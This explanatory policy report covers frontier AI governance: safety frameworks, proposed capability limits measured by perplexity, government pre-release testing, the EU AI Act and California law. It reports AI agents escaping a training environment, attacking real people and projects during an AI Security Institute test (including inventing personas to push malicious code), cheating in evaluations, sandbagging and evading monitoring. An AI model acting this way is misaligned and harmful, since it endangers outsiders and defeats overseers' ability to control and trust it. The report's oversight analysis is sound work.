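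Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling this first release experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. The delay matters to outsiders who want to check a company's promises, but it does not show that Google ignored a threshold. In December 2025, METR compared the companies' frameworks and found that both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's still included conditions for halting release and development.

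ARI overstates how alike the three records are, but one clear case is enough to support its argument for outside standards. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still write it themselves.

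### Limits for every company

If competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone, all of them could accept the same limit. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere backed *Pacing the Frontier*, an early call in this direction. In September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

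The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI had recently faced this problem when an agent escaped from its closed training environment, after which the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argue that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules.

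Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a company that accepted the principle could not proceed merely because its competitors had. But until somebody sets a level, the companies can all endorse the idea without changing what they do.

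### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress with perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators note the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

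perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, the average negative logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its exponential is 8. The model's uncertainty is then the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the average is again ln 8. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

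Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

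These numbers come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge amount of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later methods mainly harness it. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program well requires some grasp of how it works. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

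Perplexity also reflects gains from better algorithms, because a better pretrained model should have a lower loss however much computing power was used to train it. A compute threshold misses these gains. Anthropic disclosed in December, for instance, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

However, a regulator cannot tell from a model's loss which dangerous abilities it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting frontier AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. A framework with a threshold for biological weapons can specify a safeguard to match that danger, but anyone setting a limit on perplexity would have to guess which abilities lie beyond it.

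The curve also leaves out much of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains in that period came mostly from training done after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

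### Kaplan's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called the loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which set the loss beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

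| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

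Kaplan also warns that a company could shift its score by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Each company measures the loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how high they are. A common test would help, though companies would have to keep it out of their training data. Differences in how they divide text into tokens would still affect the results.

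He also objects that a limit could change how companies build AI. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. Lorica points out that companies could also use the wait to develop better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

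These objections are strong against a rule that uses perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted common limits based on loss "and other measurements", which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The dispute is mainly about how much weight to give the loss.

Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan proposed measuring a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would capture o3's advantage over GPT-4.5, but someone would still have to decide what an uncertain test result means, the same difficulty Anthropic had with its biological threshold.

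Anthropic also planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. This is one reason a limit on releases might come too late. Only people with access to the company could check an unreleased model. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which The Rupture Brief found in neither of OpenAI's essays.

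## Government tests before release

Two government bodies already test some frontier models before the public can use them. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both rely on developers to hand over unreleased models, and neither can stop a release.

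### Access by agreement

CAISI signs an agreement with each developer. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmark of cyber ability.

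AISI has had unusually deep access to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how government researchers received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary user has. The contracts are mostly confidential, and developers can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the tester may publish. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for a test.

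The developer and parts of the government see the results. At CAISI, evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force of national security experts. The public learns only what the tester or the company chooses to publish. When companies report on a new model, they sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining what the testers did.

In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

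In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, and neither side gave a public reason. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it could do little but wait for Anthropic and the US government to decide on its access.

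### What the testers look for

In its first year, AISI built tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Its biological work now also covers agents that write code. In October 2026 it published a study of whether these agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less effective.

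AISI studies loss of control by putting a model to work in a simulated AI company and checking whether it sabotages safety research. It ran this test on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release. Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for finding jailbreaks that work across many requests, even against the best defended systems.

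### An example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. On the harder tasks, AISI averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

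A real attack links many such steps together, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

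Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial systems.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

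AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, two equally capable versions could easily differ by three successes, so the improvement on The Last Ones may be partly luck. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before. If a rule required only one test for each named model, regulators could miss a change like this.

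### What success and failure prove

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model's success at a task sets a lower bound on its abilities, and it is often unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

A model's failure in a test proves much less than a success does. If a model can carry out a certain attack one time in ten, the chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a careful tester could easily conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

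Testers can also raise a model's score by using better prompts, better tools and more computing power during the test. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A state-backed hacking group might spend more than a government tester does.

Testers also have to check how a model reached a successful answer before counting it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. Models often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test may not continue in ordinary use.

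For these reasons a test is better at justifying a precaution than at clearing a model, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers were comparing an old cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. They had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access to let them download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.

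In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

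The test was partly to blame. Some instructions contained errors that led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge as intended, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs, an agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went after real targets.

AISI has since begun adding network controls and live monitoring, and its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. Some of Anthropic's tests had also reached real systems, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. In September AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in simulations and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

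Testers remove a model's filters and give it internet access to find out the most it can do, but a mistake under those conditions can hurt someone. A closed network is safer, but a model that fails there might have succeeded with tools available on the internet. Making tests both realistic and safe requires realistic simulations of the outside world, which take money and skilled staff to build.

### Budgets and staff

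In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million. He considers this too little to assess models systematically and asks for at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has called for the same amount, so the idea has support in both parties.

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government. An alignment research fund that AISI runs with outside partners had reached £27 million by February 2026, well above CAISI's entire budget.

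### The case for compulsory tests

Sexton points out that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Under a voluntary system, an AI company can withdraw at any time. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 supports him, since AISI lost its chance to test the model early enough for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

He also argues that the US government has intervened in release decisions even without a legal process for doing so. In June 2026 officials suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak, although they had not systematically evaluated the model or found it more dangerous than its rivals. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains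 hidden* (2026). If a statute set one procedure for every developer, a company could at least tell whether officials were treating it like the others.

Sexton wants the review to determine whether a model is safe to release, and to keep models that fail off the market. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He accepts that agencies can be slow while new models appear every few months, and that a president could misuse a power over releases. The risk of misuse is hard to remove because, although a law can require reasons and equal treatment, CAISI would still belong to a department whose head the president appoints.

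### OpenAI's plan: a test without a veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a compulsory test that could not block a release. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and access to classified computers. Once ready, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would examine what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

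Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) makes the fullest criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title. She argues that the test would constrain companies least when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI had enough staff for two evaluations at a time and four companies submitted models in the same week, two of the models could go on sale before their evaluations were finished. The American drug law of 1938, with its 60-day limit, had a similar weakness. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. This would deal with a backlog without giving officials a permanent veto, provided they could not keep renewing the extension.

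Even if a test were completed on time, the company could ignore the result. Publishing the result might embarrass the company, and people harmed by the model might sue. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks, but neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She also recognises the value of OpenAI's principle that no single government office should be able to stop a company from releasing a model to the public. Amodei's proposal of the same month, by contrast, would let the government block a model.

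Khan's other main concern is measurement. There are no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the self-improvement tests with the companies. Developers would then help decide what counts as dangerous. CAISI can hardly avoid consulting them, because most of the experts work for them, but Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, get independent checks and keep the final say.

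### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. The government would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as it does with financial auditors.

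In an audit of this kind, auditors would verify a company's safety claims using confidential information, including interviews with staff, records of decisions and details of how it trains its models. They would also examine internal deployment and protection against theft, which a test of a finished model can miss. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so a new version of a model could require a new review.

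*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was among the first audits to reach this level. The second level requires more access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

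An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, a waiting period for staff moving between auditors and AI companies, and other ways to fund audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That overlooks government tests by AISI and CAISI, although the companies also decide whether those two get a model.

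Khan questions whether the United States needs a private auditing industry. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government staff could start sooner, would not depend on the companies for fees and could use classified information more easily. She allows that a mix of government and private auditors may make sense if the number of models and internal deployments grows. At CAISI's present budget, though, government auditing would face the same staff shortage that makes OpenAI's deadline a problem.

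## The European Union's rules for the largest models

AISI and CAISI depend on developers to hand over their models, but the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers many other AI systems, including chatbots and cameras that read emotions.

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most capable models, classed under the Act as models "with systemic risk", have heavier duties. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises all of these companies.

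### Which models carry the heavier duties

The heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard changes as the most advanced models improve and would be hard to apply alone, so the Act adds a threshold for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law if better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete.

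The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. A small but capable model like o1-mini, which SB 1047's threshold would have excluded, could come under the Act this way.

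As Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* sets out, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. If it fails to and the Commission finds out, the Commission can itself designate the model.

A developer can contest the classification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. A company that spent 10^25 operations on a disappointing model could cite its poor test results. Strong safeguards on a capable model would probably not be enough, since the argument must rest on its capabilities.

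### From four duties to a procedure

According to a summary by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers and physical intrusion. Article 55 does not specify which tests developers must run or how much risk is too much.

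The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into a procedure. The company first writes a safety framework, much like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It must have the framework in place at least two weeks before it releases the model, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

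A company that writes a framework for its own purposes can choose which dangers to include. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. As a signatory, Anthropic has to assess the risk of cyberattacks, which have no separate entry in its own table of thresholds.

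For each of the four dangers, the company defines risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities.

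The company must include a safety margin when it compares the results with its tiers, because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do and users may get around the safeguards. The Code gives no formula for this margin. Suppose a company's next tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 52%. If earlier models gained ten percentage points once outsiders found better prompts, a sensible margin would put the new model in the higher tier.

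### When the company may not proceed

Under the Code's strictest rule, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must reduce them before continuing. Depending on the case, it may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

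This rule makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. On paper, Anthropic therefore accepted a stricter rule in Brussels than the one in its own current policy. But each company decides what counts as acceptable, and can later loosen its limits. It has to justify its criteria in the framework, and whenever it changes the framework it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with an explanation of the changes.

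CSET says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". That is a fair description of the procedure, but a company still largely decides for itself how much risk it may take until the AI Office challenges that decision.

### The report to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion false. It describes its tests, its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the following six months. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials do not have to rely on the company's summary. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify that.

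A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version at once, so officials may receive the full test results three weeks after the public gets the model. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Most outside evaluators have only an ordinary user's access to a model. Signatories agree that, after a model's release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They also agree not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

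### Security and incidents

The Code requires a company to protect its models against a group of outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also guard against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. It must defend against state hackers only if it expects them to attack. These duties do not cover a model weaker than one anyone can already download.

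How quickly a company must report an incident depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

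The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting depends on the company noticing the incident, and AISI took three days to notice when its own test went wrong.

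### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

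Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that it would hold back innovation. Euronews (2025) quoted the company as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Their refusal therefore weakens oversight less than a refusal to cooperate with AISI would, since no law requires that cooperation. But the AI Office has to assess each non-signatory's methods separately, which takes more staff time.

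### Powers without a licence

Under the AI Act, developers can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, so the Act does not create a licence. The model can go on sale while the AI Office is still reading the developer's report, and officials have to act if they want to stop it.

The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In July 2026 it adopted detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings, according to the law firm Sorainen. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

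The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. A rich company could absorb such a fine more easily than the loss of the European market, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent. The exception is open-weight models, because nobody can recall their copies.

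Developers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Before the package passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 51, so the threshold remains 10^25.

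### The first four months of enforcement

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff when the powers took effect, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission also had to consider the reaction of President Trump, who had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under another law.

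The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some of the letters concerned safety and others copyright.

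The first known action over a specific incident followed break-ins by AI agents that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had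 changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No fine or order to withdraw a model had been reported.

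Part of the difficulty is checking what companies report. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can legally run its own evaluations, but it needs people who can do them.

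A legal dispute could matter more than staffing. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, because its signatories, including both companies, agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it implements. The Act's reach may also depend on whether the models were already on sale in the EU, and in September the Commission would not say which versions were available there. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office might have no power over a model that attacks outsiders from the developer's own systems until that model reaches customers.

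## California and New York's disclosure laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill went further than the EU's rules for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes developers publish their safety plans but lets them decide what to release. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws.

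### What SB 1047 would have required

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

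The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or used it inside the company except to train or evaluate it. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

### The dispute and the veto

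The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an earlier version in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee argued that the bill's demands were "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and the risk assessments resembled what the companies already claimed to do. It also denied that the bill created a licensing regime.

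OpenAI, Yann LeCun and several members of Congress opposed it. Critics called its wording vague and feared it would strengthen the largest companies. They also argued that a duty to take "reasonable care" would force developers to be confident that nobody could cause a catastrophe with their models. Supporters answered that reasonable care does not mean certainty and that existing law already expected such care of AI developers.

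Developers of open-weight models had particular reason to worry. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the ban on unreasonable risk also extended to many modified versions. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have had to consider how other people might modify it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, even when no one used it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

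The law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues. Like the vetoed bill, it does not cover small, dangerous models, so the threshold alone probably does not explain the veto. The two measures differ much more in what they require of developers.

### What the policy report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, was one of the report's three leaders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how Wiener's new bill drew on the report.

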